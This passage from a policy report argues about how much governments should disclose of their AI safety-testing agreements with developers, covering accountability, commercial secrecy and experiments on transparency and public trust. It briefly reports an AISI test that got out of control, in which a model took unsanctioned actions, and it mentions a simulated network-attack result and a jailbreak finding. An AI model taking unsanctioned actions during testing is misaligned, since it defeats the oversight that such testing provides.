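Overall results can often be made public even when the techniques have to stay secret. AISI reported in April 2026 that the preview version of Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to finish AISI's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. That result shows how capable the model was without revealing how to carry out any of the steps. The security argument for secrecy therefore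 covers dangerous methods, the parts of results that would help an attacker, and the details of unfinished repairs.

The government cited national security when it withheld the names of trusted partners in October. This might be justified, because a list of partners could show thieves whom to target. Homeland Security News Wire links the government's restrictions in June partly to reports that unauthorised people had gained access to restricted models. But trusted partners use the model and are not parties to the testing agreement, so protecting their names is no reason to hide which developers have signed one.

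### Companies would share less if their secrets could leak

An evaluator learns more when a company shares the design of its safeguards, a list of known weaknesses and an unreleased model. Rivals would want all three, as well as the launch date, which would help them time their own releases. Tech Policy Press' *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* describes a trade-off between protecting companies' technology and encouraging them to share models with a growing number of government institutes. A company that expects leaks will share less, leaving the government with a poorer understanding of the risks.

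The design of a safety filter can be a trade secret, but that doesn't easily justify withholding an agreement, which can require a company to supply "safeguard documentation" without including any of it. Launch dates are also secret only until the launch. If an agreement does contain technical details, officials can redact them.

In January, a British minister refused to say which models AISI had received, citing commercial and other sensitivities, even though the MP's question, which Parallel Parliament records, was about models already on the market. Confirming that AISI had tested them would not have revealed an upcoming launch.

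The minister could reply that a government has to refuse to confirm access every time, because if it refuses only in sensitive cases, people will learn that a refusal means the case is sensitive. This argument is reasonable only if the government refuses consistently, and Britain hasn't. In September, after reports that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, a government spokesperson pointed out that AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

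Commercial confidentiality justifies leaving a company's technical details out of the published methods and results, and withholding results about an unreleased model until it launches. It may also justify withholding the names of trusted partners, as the US government argues, but it rarely justifies withholding the developer's own name.

### Companies might refuse to take part

Testing is voluntary, so a company that dislikes a disclosure can leave. Publishing the terms could expose it to criticism if they were weak, or to demands from other governments if they were generous. A promise to repair serious flaws might also be cited in a lawsuit. If testing brings the company only modest benefits, these risks could outweigh them. The government might then have a public agreement but no model to test, which would be worse for safety than secret access.

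It is doubtful that publicity harms companies that much. No company is publicly known to have left a testing agreement because a government announced or published it. Anthropic and OpenAI renegotiated their American agreements, which were announced in 2024, and stayed in them. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in 2026, after seeing NIST publicly announce the first two. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of weaknesses that government testers had found in their products, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) described both collaborations as ongoing. Both companies gave AISI further models in 2026.

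Companies also publicise government reviews when it suits them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly confirmed that the company had submitted Astra for American review and called the process "productive", according to CBS News. Google announced in July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

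The best evidence that bad publicity might drive companies away from testing is Anthropic's decision not to give Mythos 5.1 to AISI before launch. Anthropic launched the model four weeks after AISI's August report on the test that got out of control, in which Mythos 5 took most of the unsanctioned actions. According to The Next Web, citing the Financial Times, this was the first time a company had kept a major model from the institute before launch.

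But American policy seems more likely than AISI's report to have caused Anthropic's decision. OpenAI, whose model appeared in the same report, let AISI test Astra at about the same time. Anthropic gave comparable American organisations access to Mythos 5.1, and British officials suspected that American companies were falling into line with the Trump administration. The White House's request that the United States test first, reported later that month, is consistent with that suspicion. Anthropic also seemed willing to accept other outside scrutiny. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that it offered "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed security incidents at OpenAI. However, Anthropic had not publicly explained its decision, so publicity may have played some part.

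Defenders of secrecy can reasonably reply that companies may like announcing their cooperation but still refuse to publish what they promised. Neither Britain nor the United States appears to have released the text of an access agreement. The evidence therefore shows that companies tolerate public knowledge of an agreement's existence and parties, and even of some embarrassing results, but there is much less evidence of how they would react to publication of the full text.

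Secrecy can also discourage companies from joining an agreement. According to Semafor, people in the industry worried in August that firms left out of the White House briefing might not join the framework because they knew too little about it. At the same briefing, officials said they would hold a public event later that month to promote the framework, so they apparently didn't think publicity in general would scare companies away.

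The risk that companies will withdraw is therefore a reason to consult them before publishing an agreement's unusual terms, and perhaps particular test results. A government that wants to withhold more than that should be able to point to a company that has objected.

### People speak more frankly in private

Testers and company engineers have to discuss problems that neither side fully understands yet, such as the ChatGPT Agent flaws that OpenAI's engineers first dismissed. People argue more freely when they don't expect their mistakes to become public. If every message might be published, staff would write less down and lawyers would check the rest, so the evaluator might miss a serious flaw. The US government's claim in October that FOIA protects its internal deliberations depends on similar reasoning.

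The argument that secrecy lets people speak candidly works well for emails and early drafts but poorly for a signed agreement, which lawyers on both sides negotiate and expect other people to rely on. Publishing the agreement would probably do little to change what engineers tell each other months later.

The prospect of publication could affect the testing itself. A company that expects a public report may dispute every finding, and an evaluator that depends on the company's goodwill may soften its wording. This is plausible, though nobody appears to have measured it in AI testing. AISI's August report is one counterexample, since it disclosed the institute's own mistakes as well as the models' actions. The British government evidently thought some publicity was compatible with frank testing, because it promised "publicly accountable evaluations" in AISI's founding document.

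The need for frankness can justify withholding correspondence, drafts, preliminary results and discussions about how to respond to a finding. It cannot justify withholding the final decision, which the company and the government must be able to defend.

### Published terms could weaken the government's hand

An evaluator may keep an agreement secret so that a concession to one developer doesn't become the starting point for every later negotiation. Suppose one developer agrees to provide its models two months before launch in return for a veto over any report. If the next developer can read that agreement, it will probably ask for the same veto and may still offer its models only two weeks before launch. This matters more for a government that can't compel testing, because it has little to offer besides concessions.

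No government appears to have publicly given this reason for withholding an AI testing agreement. The argument is also incomplete, because publication could help officials as well as the company. The next developer would see the two months as well as the veto, and officials could ask why it was offering less. With secret individual deals, there is also a risk that officials will favour some companies over others. Protect Democracy argues that the Trump administration has already used its regulatory power to set companies against one another.

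Secrecy may give a government a bargaining advantage, since companies could use published concessions more skilfully than officials use published commitments. That advantage lasts only while negotiations are going on. Once the main developers have signed, the government can publish the terms and apply them to newcomers. Bargaining therefore justifies, at most, withholding special concessions in the text for a limited time. This reason doesn't apply to the August 2026 framework, which is a single text for all companies.

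### Existence, parties and standard clauses

None of the six arguments usually justifies hiding that an agreement exists, and the exceptions are narrow. Disclosing an agreement to test a secret model built for an intelligence agency could reveal the project. A start-up that hadn't yet told anyone it was developing a model might also have a fair claim to secrecy, but only until it announced the product.

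The same exceptions apply to the parties. A full list would also show which developers hadn't signed. That might embarrass those companies, but embarrassment alone isn't a security risk, and the list wouldn't reveal how their models work.

The case for secrecy is even weaker for standard clauses, such as those on how much time testers get, who owns an invention, who may publish and how either side can leave. NIST published its standard terms for cooperative research agreements in 2009, including the rules on inventions, without waiting for a particular company to sign. The June executive order disclosed the 30-day limit on early access and the subjects the government's conditions would cover. Officials could reasonably remove details of where the government stores a model and who can open it from a published agreement, because those details would help a thief.

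Secrecy also did little to keep the framework's main terms from rival states, since Axios reported several of them on the day of the White House meeting. But a small American developer that wanted to join still couldn't check the actual wording.

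## What does disclosure do for accountability?

Disclosure lets outsiders compare what officials and companies did with what they had agreed to do. A congressional committee can learn a lot from a closed briefing, but a smaller AI developer needs to see the agreement's wording, and a customer needs to know how the model performed in testing. There is some evidence of unequal treatment, industry influence and pressure in recent US AI policy, though little of it concerns how officials have used the August 2026 framework. Secrecy lends the most support to the charge that a hidden review gives the public no real assurance.

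In a 2007 article, Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined accountability as a relationship in which someone must explain and justify their conduct to others, who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Publishing a document helps officials explain their conduct and helps others judge it. But publication achieves little if no reader has power over the officials, whereas a committee that controls their budget can hold them to account in private.

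### Legislators

Legislators decide whether to pass a law, how much money an agency gets and whether to call its officials to testify. While the framework's terms are secret, legislators can't check whether the administration treats developers of similar models alike, or which law it relies on when it restricts one of them. On 3 August, the five Democratic senators wrote to the administration asking it to clarify nine points (U.S. Senate, 2026). They asked which officials decide, by what criteria and under which legal powers. They also asked whether a company can appeal, whether independent experts can take part in the benchmarking, and how officials record the model changes they request informally. The administration could answer all of this without revealing any test questions.

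Members of both parties told Politico that the administration had not informed them before it imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June, according to Omni's *Anthropicbråk blåser liv i kongressens AI-debatt*, a Swedish summary. The executive order behind the framework does little to prevent this from happening again. Hickok points out that it doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

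Two Republican senators have also asked for more information. In June, Budd (2026) urged the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible, arguing that outside researchers build on it and that it helps American businesses avoid insecure Chinese models. In August, Senator Jim Banks asked the Treasury for a staff briefing within 60 days on models that companies use internally but have not released (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026).

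Congress is also considering its own rules in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put oversight of advanced AI under a civilian-led federal framework. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor, told Nolan that AI governance belongs where it "can be seen and questioned", not inside the national security agencies. Without seeing the White House's text, legislators can't tell which parts of the existing system such a bill would keep and which it would replace.

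The administration can ignore a letter more easily than a subpoena. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will gain subpoena power when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. A committee could then subpoena the framework if the White House still refused to publish it, although the White House might fight the subpoena in court.

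### Courts

A judge can usually review a government decision only when someone affected by it brings a case. The judge then needs to know what officials decided, what power they used and why, but an informal understanding may leave no record of any of these.

In 2026, the Defense Department formally labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk," and the company challenged the decision in two federal courts, according to the Associated Press' *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI* (2026). TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale* reports that a judge has found the blacklisting unlawful. By contrast, OpenAI's informal agreement with the government that year to limit GPT-5.6 left no public order for the company, its customers or its rivals to challenge.

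Under the framework, a court would have trouble checking whether officials were right to treat a model as covered. De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* that a developer can't meaningfully challenge a decision it doesn't understand. If being covered only leads to an optional review, the developer may have nothing to challenge. But if the government later used the finding that a model is covered to justify export controls, the developer would need to know the basis for that finding.

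### The press and researchers

Reporters and researchers can find and publicise mistakes, though they can't punish officials. Without the methods and results, they can't judge whether the tests are any good. Aya Ibrahim, a senior fellow at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, made this point in August and added that the public also can't see which organisations helped shape the framework.

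A dispute in June showed how much outside experts can contribute and what limits them. After the government restricted Anthropic's models, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives asked the government to reverse the decision and adopt an open, scientific process for assessing AI risks. Many of them could compare Anthropic's models with others they used in their work. They wrote that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting software flaws but "not uniquely good", according to the Associated Press.

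The experts could not assess the government's evidence because officials had cited a national security concern without disclosing what it was. According to the senators' letter, the concern was later described as a "narrow jailbreak finding", meaning a limited way of getting round the model's safeguards. Officials may have known something that the experts did not. The controls have since ended, but outsiders still can't tell whether Anthropic fixed a serious flaw or the government overreacted to a minor one.

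Leaks only partly make up for not publishing an agreement's text. Nolan, for instance, takes the reported limit on employees' access to mean the developer's own staff, but the executive order suggests it means government staff. The difference matters to a company that uses its unreleased models for its own work, and reading the clause would probably settle the question.

### Rival companies

Smaller developers and those that release open models complain that they were left out while their largest competitors helped to write the rules. The administration generally excluded them from its talks, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). Nolan reports that some fear customers will come to prefer closed models that appear "government-approved". Companies working with open models don't know whether they could submit one for review or what would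 happen if they did.

Being left out of the framework may also help a developer catch up with the leaders, because it avoids the review and any delay the review causes. The harm to excluded companies is still mostly a prediction, since none appears to have publicly identified a customer it lost because of the framework. But these companies can't estimate how much staying out or joining would hurt them without knowing the terms.

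Companies that want to use advanced models have a related complaint. About 100 organisations have early access, and the government has published no criteria for choosing them, according to De Mooy. Suppose two security firms sell competing products and only the first gets a powerful new model a month early. The second cannot find out whether it failed a security check, asked too late or was never considered. Publishing the criteria would help the second firm even if the list of organisations stayed secret.

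Developers also need to know in advance whether a model is likely to be covered, because a review could affect their launch plans. De Mooy notes that the government has long published technical thresholds in export-control rules, such as encryption key length, while keeping its assessment methods classified.

### Customers

A hospital or bank that buys an AI product may be somewhat reassured to hear that the government tested it, but the buyer can't check whether the government tested the same version, whether the model did well, or whether a bad result delayed the release. De Mooy expects that companies will be able to advertise that a model "successfully completed" the 30-day review. No public document defines success, so the phrase might mean only that the review period ended.

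Outside testing is supposed to give the public an independent check on the developer's claims. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that it also helps a business tell, after something goes wrong, whether it installed the product badly or the model had a flaw nobody could have foreseen. If the review is secret, the business doesn't know what the testers had ruled out. TecnoAndroid similarly argues that after a failure, outsiders can't tell whether the government never finished its review, used outdated tests or skipped some checks.

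Customers also depend on continued access. When Anthropic switched off two models in June, businesses that had built products on them lost an important supplier without warning. Published criteria might have helped those businesses judge the risk and arrange a substitute, though they would not have prevented the loss.

### Allied governments

An allied government has to decide whether to build public services on models that Washington might restrict. It also has to decide whether to rely on American test results or run its own tests, and it can't make that choice well without knowing what the Americans tested. Hickok doubts that many foreign governments would trust the NSA, an intelligence agency, to certify AI systems for them.

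The five senators warned that unpredictable restrictions could lead allies and businesses to adopt Chinese models instead. Sam Bresnick, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks this exaggerates the role of policy. In *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026), he said that companies choose Chinese models mainly because they are cheap and easy to adapt, though he agreed that the administration's unpredictability makes matters worse. He added that China might cut off foreign access to its best models.

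Allies need a public text less than customers or rival developers do, because the United States could send them a copy in confidence. Britain, for example, needed to know in September whether it would get models before their release and how long that policy would last. A private answer would have been enough for planning, but it would not have let Parliament judge whether British ministers had negotiated well.

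### Critics from different sides

Critics of the framework disagree about what is wrong with it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects it to become too burdensome, and told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal, both Democrats, suspect that companies made it too weak.

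Opponents and advocates of regulation can agree on publication, since each side wants to check its own suspicions. On 9 September, 28 organisations asked President Trump to release the framework's text, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. The signatories included the conservative group Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some passages, but argued that it has a duty to disclose the framework's standards, requirements and structure. Rocco reports in *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* that Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in August that a rulebook can restrain companies only if outsiders know the rules.

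Critics mainly object that officials favour some companies, that the industry has captured its evaluators, that the government puts unlawful pressure on developers, and that the reviews offer empty assurance.

### Favouritism

The government used a compulsory order against Anthropic but held informal talks with OpenAI. Allen, writing for Protect Democracy, accuses the administration of retaliating against AI companies that set limits on how the government could use their technology. The judge's reported finding on the blacklisting gives that accusation some support.

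Officials may have treated the companies differently because the companies' models posed different risks, rather than out of favouritism, and the restrictions on both lasted roughly two to three weeks. There is also no public evidence that officials have used the framework itself to reward or punish anyone. The senators asked how the administration would ensure consistent treatment of developers whose models have comparable capabilities. To judge whether treatment is consistent, outsiders would need the criteria and at least a summary of how officials applied them.

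### Capture

In an October letter, Senators Warren and Blumenthal alleged capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策*, an article by 李 on a Chinese financial news site, gives a fuller account. According to the senators, a May draft from the Office of the National Cyber Director would have required a 60-day government evaluation followed by 75 days of testing by a limited group of users, and would have let the government block a model it judged too dangerous.

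The senators cited press reports that the administration made the scheme voluntary after executives at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected. The administration later cut the review period from 90 days to 30, reportedly after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI raised concerns with Trump. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told a Senate hearing in June that the order struck a good balance, and he denied that officials had scaled it back, according to FedScoop (2026). His denial is hard to reconcile with the reported drafts.

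These reports are fairly good evidence that companies influenced the order. They don't establish capture, because officials routinely consult industry on technical rules and may have found the objections convincing. The senators requested records that could help show whether it was capture or persuasion, including the drafts, notes of meetings, and a 31-question survey that officials reportedly sent to the industry. They also asked whether officials had consulted anyone outside the industry.

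Evidence that companies have captured CAISI is weaker, since the order to stop publishing its assessments reportedly came from the White House. But CAISI depends on companies for access to unreleased models, which gives it a reason to avoid offending them. No public evidence shows that it softened a finding, though such evidence would be hard to find because CAISI has published so few findings.

### Unlawful pressure

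Critics who make this charge think the framework is voluntary only in name. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reports that Jessica Ji, an analyst at the same Georgetown centre as Bresnick, calls it a system of soft compliance, in which a company can't really refuse once the White House sees a national security risk. Mondaq's *License To Model*, an analysis for businesses, similarly describes a "voluntary" framework backed by the threat of immediate export controls.

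The June controls on Anthropic are strong evidence that the government can pressure a developer. They are weaker evidence that it did so unlawfully, because Congress has given the Commerce Department export-control powers, and the finding on the blacklisting concerned a different decision. Nobody has shown that officials threatened a company with export controls to make it join the framework. Such a threat would probably be made in a phone call or meeting, so publishing the framework might not reveal it. The senators' question about how officials record informal requests addresses this problem more directly.

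### Empty assurance

Secrecy is much of the evidence for this charge. The reviews may be excellent, but the public has no way to know, so a statement that one took place should do little to reassure anyone. For example, Altman's description of the Astra review as "productive" leaves open what the reviewers looked for and whether they found anything.

The criticism applies less to British testing, because AISI has published results for some named models and, in August, an account of its own mistakes. But even in Britain, customers usually can't find out whether a finding delayed a model's launch.

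### What defenders of secrecy can reply

Voluntary safety reviews may need less public justification than regulation as far as the participating developers are concerned, provided that they really are free to refuse. A voluntary review takes away no legal rights, companies can decline terms they dislike, and the executive order rules out using its review provisions to create a licence. In these respects, the framework is closer to a private contract than to a regulation. The case for less public justification is weaker for everyone else, because officials help choose which organisations get a powerful model early, and the firms they pass over never agreed to that.

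Closed briefings can also inform legislators without informing adversaries. Congress already oversees much intelligence work this way, and the five senators said they would accept a classified annex to an unclassified answer. Officials could even tell a committee more in a briefing than in a published text, since they could discuss particular models and results. But members may be unable to check what they hear with outside experts, and officials may brief them too late, as they reportedly did in June. Closed briefings also wouldn't inform customers or rival companies.

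The hardest objection to answer is that a published agreement proves little about practice. A government could publish fair criteria for early access and then ignore them, or promise a thorough review and assign only two people to it. Even so, publication gives outsiders a standard to check against. If the published framework promised equal treatment, an excluded company could cite the clause and ask why officials had not followed it. To show whether a failed test delayed a release, the government or the company would also have to disclose the result, the planned launch date and what changed in between.

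## Does disclosure raise public trust?

Disclosure probably raises public trust a little on average, judging by experiments on other government activities, but the effect depends heavily on what people learn. Negotiating an agreement openly seems to increase support for it, while evidence that an agency is failing at its job can reduce trust in the agency. No published experiment appears to have tested the effect of disclosing an AI testing agreement, so these findings apply to AI only by analogy.

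### Trust and trustworthiness

The philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguishes trust from trustworthiness. An institution is trustworthy if it is honest and does what it says it will do. Trust is other people's willingness to rely on it, and they can mistakenly believe a con artist or doubt an honest professional. A government could therefore win trust for its AI testing by testing well and letting people check, or merely through good publicity.

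In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, O'Neill (2002) argues that openness can lower trust without making anyone more trustworthy. Too much unsorted information leaves readers unsure what to believe. People who know that everything they write will become public may also be less truthful, as employers are when they write bland references. She thinks the real threat to trust is deception, and that some secrecy does no harm. Patients, for example, expect their doctors to keep what they hear confidential.

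Her historical evidence is weaker than her reasoning. She observes that trust in Britain seemed to fall while transparency grew, but this doesn't show that one caused the other. She also doubts that trust fell at all, since people who tell pollsters they distrust hospital consultants still want their operations and are annoyed by delays.

For AI testing, the most useful part of O'Neill's argument is that people place trust well when they can trace a claim to its source and check it. Most readers couldn't use a thousand pages of test transcripts, but they could use a short statement of which version the evaluator tested, for how long and with what result, especially if the evaluator confirmed it. If Larkspur AI, the invented company in the first section, kept quiet about its remaining fault in order to mislead people, O'Neill would presumably consider that worse than keeping the test questions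 secret.

### When people read more about an agency's work

Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of transparency on trust in government*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands and three similar ones in South Korea, with 381 Dutch and 279 Korean students. The Dutch students read web pages about a city's policy on air pollution, and the Koreans read about their national government's policy on identity theft. Control groups read nothing before the questionnaire, in which all participants rated the government's competence, benevolence and honesty on a five-point scale.

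The table gives the average competence ratings, with the control group's first. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the control group.

| What the web pages showed | Netherlands | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| A full account of how officials reached a decision | 3.38 → 3.28 | 2.66 → 1.73* |
| The policy's strengths and weaknesses | 3.22 → 3.02 | 2.37 → 1.97* |
| Good results | 3.15 → 3.23 | 2.93 → 3.23 |
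| Bad results | 3.15 → 3.07 | 2.93 → 1.87* |

Openness never significantly raised competence ratings, and in South Korea it lowered them sharply in three of the four comparisons. It had no significant effect on ratings of honesty or benevolence in either country. The honesty result is surprising, because one might expect a more open agency to seem more honest.

Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues suggest that Koreans reacted more strongly because they accept more distance between rulers and ruled, and so expect more of their government. The study can't establish this because the two groups read about different policies from different levels of government. The Koreans may have disliked what they learned about identity theft policy rather than the openness. Most of the comparisons rest on about 50 people or fewer. The paper describes the overall Dutch result for policy outcomes as significant,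 but its p-value is 0.158, above the paper's threshold of 0.05. The Dutch experiments are therefore weak evidence of any effect.

Jenny de Fine Licht, a Swedish political scientist, gave ordinary citizens a description of a case in which public health care had to prioritize between two groups. She tested whether an open process led them to accept the decision and trust the system more (abstract excerpted in DemocracySpot's *Does transparency lead to trust?*, 2013). The subtitle of her 2011 article refers to a "potentially negative effect" on legitimacy, and Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues cite the article among studies that found limited benefits at best. The nearest parallel in AI testing is the choice of trusted partners. Published criteria would let a rejected firm see why it lost, but the reason might displease it more than secrecy would.

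Simply having a right to information doesn't seem to reassure people either. Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin ran two survey experiments on awareness of rights under FOIA (*Latent transparency and trust in government*). People who knew about these rights trusted government agencies no more than the control groups did, and perhaps slightly less.

DemocracySpot also quotes research that calls transparency a "hygiene factor", meaning that people mind when it is missing but give no credit for it otherwise. According to that research, trust can even fall if people find the government less open than they had hoped. Releasing the August 2026 framework with most of its seven pages blacked out might have that effect.

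### Bad news about a product and bad news about the tester

Michael Bang Petersen and three colleagues at Aarhus University ran preregistered experiments, published in 2021, in which more than 13,000 people, half of them Danes and half Americans, read different messages about Covid-19 vaccines. Messages that were open about a vaccine's negative features made people less willing to take it but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust, fed conspiracy theories and didn't make people more willing to be vaccinated, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*.

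If AI testing works the same way, a published report that a model's safeguards had failed would make customers warier of the model and more confident in the evaluator. This would give a state evaluator, but not the developer, a reason to publish. Greater trust in the evaluator also wouldn't mean that the public had become more comfortable with AI.

The vaccine results seem to conflict with the Korean results, in which bad news lowered the government's standing, possibly because a health authority is not to blame for a vaccine's side effects, whereas a government is responsible for its own failing identity theft policy. By that reasoning, AISI would gain trust by reporting that a company's filter had failed and might lose some by reporting that its own test had got out of control, as it did in August 2026. That would be a poor reason to stay silent, because hiding its failures would make AISI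 less trustworthy even if people trusted it more.

Other experiments tested what happens when officials sound certain and later information contradicts them. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) showed 328 British adults either a confident government announcement about how well Covid-19 vaccines worked or one that admitted uncertainty. Both groups then read conflicting information. People who had seen the confident announcement lost more trust in the government. Their intention to get vaccinated also fell further, by a small to moderate 0.34 standard deviations.

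Stedtnitz et al. found something similar in a two-stage online experiment with 2,165 people in December 2020. Giving a range for a hypothetical vaccine's safety and effectiveness did not make people doubt the figures or refuse the vaccine. When the results later turned out worse than expected but still within the range, people who had seen the range kept more of their confidence. In a British trial from April 2021, described by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, people trusted a balanced message about vaccines no less than a persuasive one. Those with neutral or negative views of the vaccine found the balanced message slightly more trustworthy.

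These results suggest a risk in saying only that "the government has tested this model". If the model later causes harm, people may feel more misled than if they had heard that the government tested it for ten days and only for hacking. A similar loss of trust followed two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which regulators had approved.

Admitting uncertainty can also reduce trust. *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (University of Copenhagen, 2026) describes an international study of a change the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention made to its vaccine messages in 2025. Even subtle changes in wording affected people's views of both the vaccines and the authorities. An evaluator would probably do better to state a specific limit of its testing, such as a risk it didn't test for, than to attach general doubts to every result.

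### Secret agreements and secret information

Of these studies, a survey experiment with 2,575 people in Germany in July 2017 is the closest to the question of a testing agreement. The experiments above mostly changed what people read about a policy or product, while this one changed only what they heard about how an agreement was negotiated. Participants read about an imaginary agreement between the European Union and Australia, on either trade or the environment, with one likely benefit and one possible drawback. Some heard that negotiators had put every proposal online immediately. Others heard that the public had no access until the talks were over, when the results went online. A third group heard nothing about the process.

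People who heard that the talks had been secret were about 20 percentage points less likely to rate the agreement favourably than those who heard that they had been open. The gap was almost the same for the trade and environmental agreements. Compared with hearing nothing either way, hearing that the talks were secret reduced support for both agreements. Hearing that they were open raised support by 11 points for the trade agreement but not for the environmental one, which about three-quarters of people already liked.

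Even in the experiment's secret version, the public could see the results once the talks ended. Publishing a finished AI testing agreement might therefore not fully make up for negotiating it privately with a few large companies. However, the experiment measured people's opinions of the agreement, not their trust in the negotiators.

The government's reason for secrecy also matters. *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* (Myrick 2023) tested how American adults responded to different justifications for negotiating in secret. They generally disliked secrecy, but were more willing to accept it when it protected sensitive information or made an agreement more likely, and less willing when the government wanted to avoid criticism at home. If Americans think about AI agreements in the same way, the White House would lose less support by explaining why particular passages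 are sensitive than by withholding the whole framework without a reason.

Three earlier experiments suggest that this dislike of secrecy is fairly weak. In *Why So Secretive?*, Myrick asked Americans about covert operations abroad, varying whether the government had kept them secret and whether they had worked. People slightly preferred openness but cared much more about success. A secret AI review that seemed to prevent a disaster might therefore be popular. But the public can rarely tell whether a disaster was prevented, so people would have to trust the government's account.

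Secrecy can also make information look better than it is. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments on American foreign policy in which people used secrecy as a sign of quality. A press account of the research, reposted on a web forum, describes two of them (*how secrecy can distort data*, 2013).

In the first experiment, 97 Americans played State Department advisers and judged four foreign politicians, each with one good and one bad fact on file. Their support averaged 3.01 out of 5 when the good fact was secret and 2.53 when the bad fact was secret. In the second, 56 students read two policy papers on a sale of military aircraft. They rated the National Security Council's paper 8 out of 11 when they thought it had been secret and 6.89 when they thought it had always been public. Both papers were real, and the researchers had them only because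 the government had released them under FOIA, according to their article, which Schneier quotes in *Secret Information Is More Trusted*. In the third experiment, people also thought better of other people's decisions when they were based on secret information.

These samples were small, and the subject was foreign policy. But the results don't contradict the German ones, because people can dislike a secret process and still assume that secret evidence is good. A voter might resent the White House for hiding its framework and still trust a classified test more than a published one, assuming without evidence that it is more rigorous. Experts may be less trusting, judging by the cybersecurity specialists who opposed the June restrictions on Anthropic's models.

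Partial disclosure can also benefit a government. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) reports two survey experiments on nationally representative samples, and argues that comments from unnamed officials can raise support for military action because people infer that the action will succeed. But the unnamed people who described the August 2026 framework to reporters may not have reassured anyone, because some pointed out gaps in it.

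### How far the results agree

Cucciniello et al. (2017) found 187 studies of government transparency from 1990 to 2015, covering many outcomes besides trust. A meta-analysis of 436 estimates from 49 studies on trust in government found a positive and statistically significant average effect of 0.13. This effect is small by the usual conventions, but it counts against the claim that openness generally destroys trust, which the Korean results alone might suggest.

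The effect also varied considerably around the average. It was weaker when people got the information online and when the information was about how officials made a decision. It also changed unevenly with the amount of information and how favourable it was, so trust did not rise steadily with more disclosure. A testing agreement would probably appear on a government website and would largely describe a procedure, which are two reasons to expect a smaller gain in trust than the average.

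### What carries over to AI testing

The safest inference is that a government shouldn't promise that publication will make people trust its testing. It is also reasonable to expect that confident claims will reduce trust if events contradict them, since two separate experiments suggest this. The finding that people dislike secretly negotiated agreements probably applies to safety-testing agreements too, because the German participants reacted in much the same way to two different subjects.

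The size of any effect in these experiments doesn't carry over to AI testing. Vaccination is a decision about one's own body, while few people will ever decide whether to use a model because of a government test. *Transparency and Trust in Government*, which reports an online experiment with 570 people, draws on a theory that new information moves people less when they already know the subject. If the theory is right, opinions about AI evaluators could shift quite easily, for better or worse, because most people know little about AI testing. A testing agreement also involves both a government and a company, and most of these experiments asked about only one institution. Publishing an agreement could raise trust in the government and lower it in the company, or the reverse.

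Opinion polls alone can't show whether disclosure raises trust. Myrick cites a 2012 poll in which Americans were more willing to use open military force against Iran's nuclear programme than covert action. They may have disliked secrecy or expected covert action to fail. Similarly, a poll in which most people wanted AI test results published would show demand for publication, but not how people would react to reading that a model had failed. Broad questions about trust are also hard to interpret. O'Neill points out that she might trust her bank with her current account but not her life savings, and someone might likewise trust a government to test for hacking but not to judge political bias.

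An experiment on testing agreements would need to measure the effect of each kind of disclosure separately. All participants could read about the same company, model and state evaluator. One group would learn only that an agreement exists. Other groups would also read its main terms, or learn that the government had withheld them, with or without a reason. Researchers could also vary the test result and whether the company had fixed any fault before launch. Participants would rate their trust in the evaluator and the company separately and say whether they would use the model. A few weeks later, they could read about an accident involving the model and answer the same questions again.

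To test O'Neill's distinction, the researchers would also have to vary the quality of the testing. Some participants would read about an evaluator who had two months and full access to the model, and others about one who had two days and a restricted version of it. If disclosure works, it would raise trust in the thorough evaluator and lower trust in the hurried one. Average trust might then stay the same, even though participants had become much better at judging whom to trust.

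If publishing the terms changed trust by 0.13 standard deviations, such an experiment would need about 930 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. The Korean experiments averaged fewer than 30 per group.

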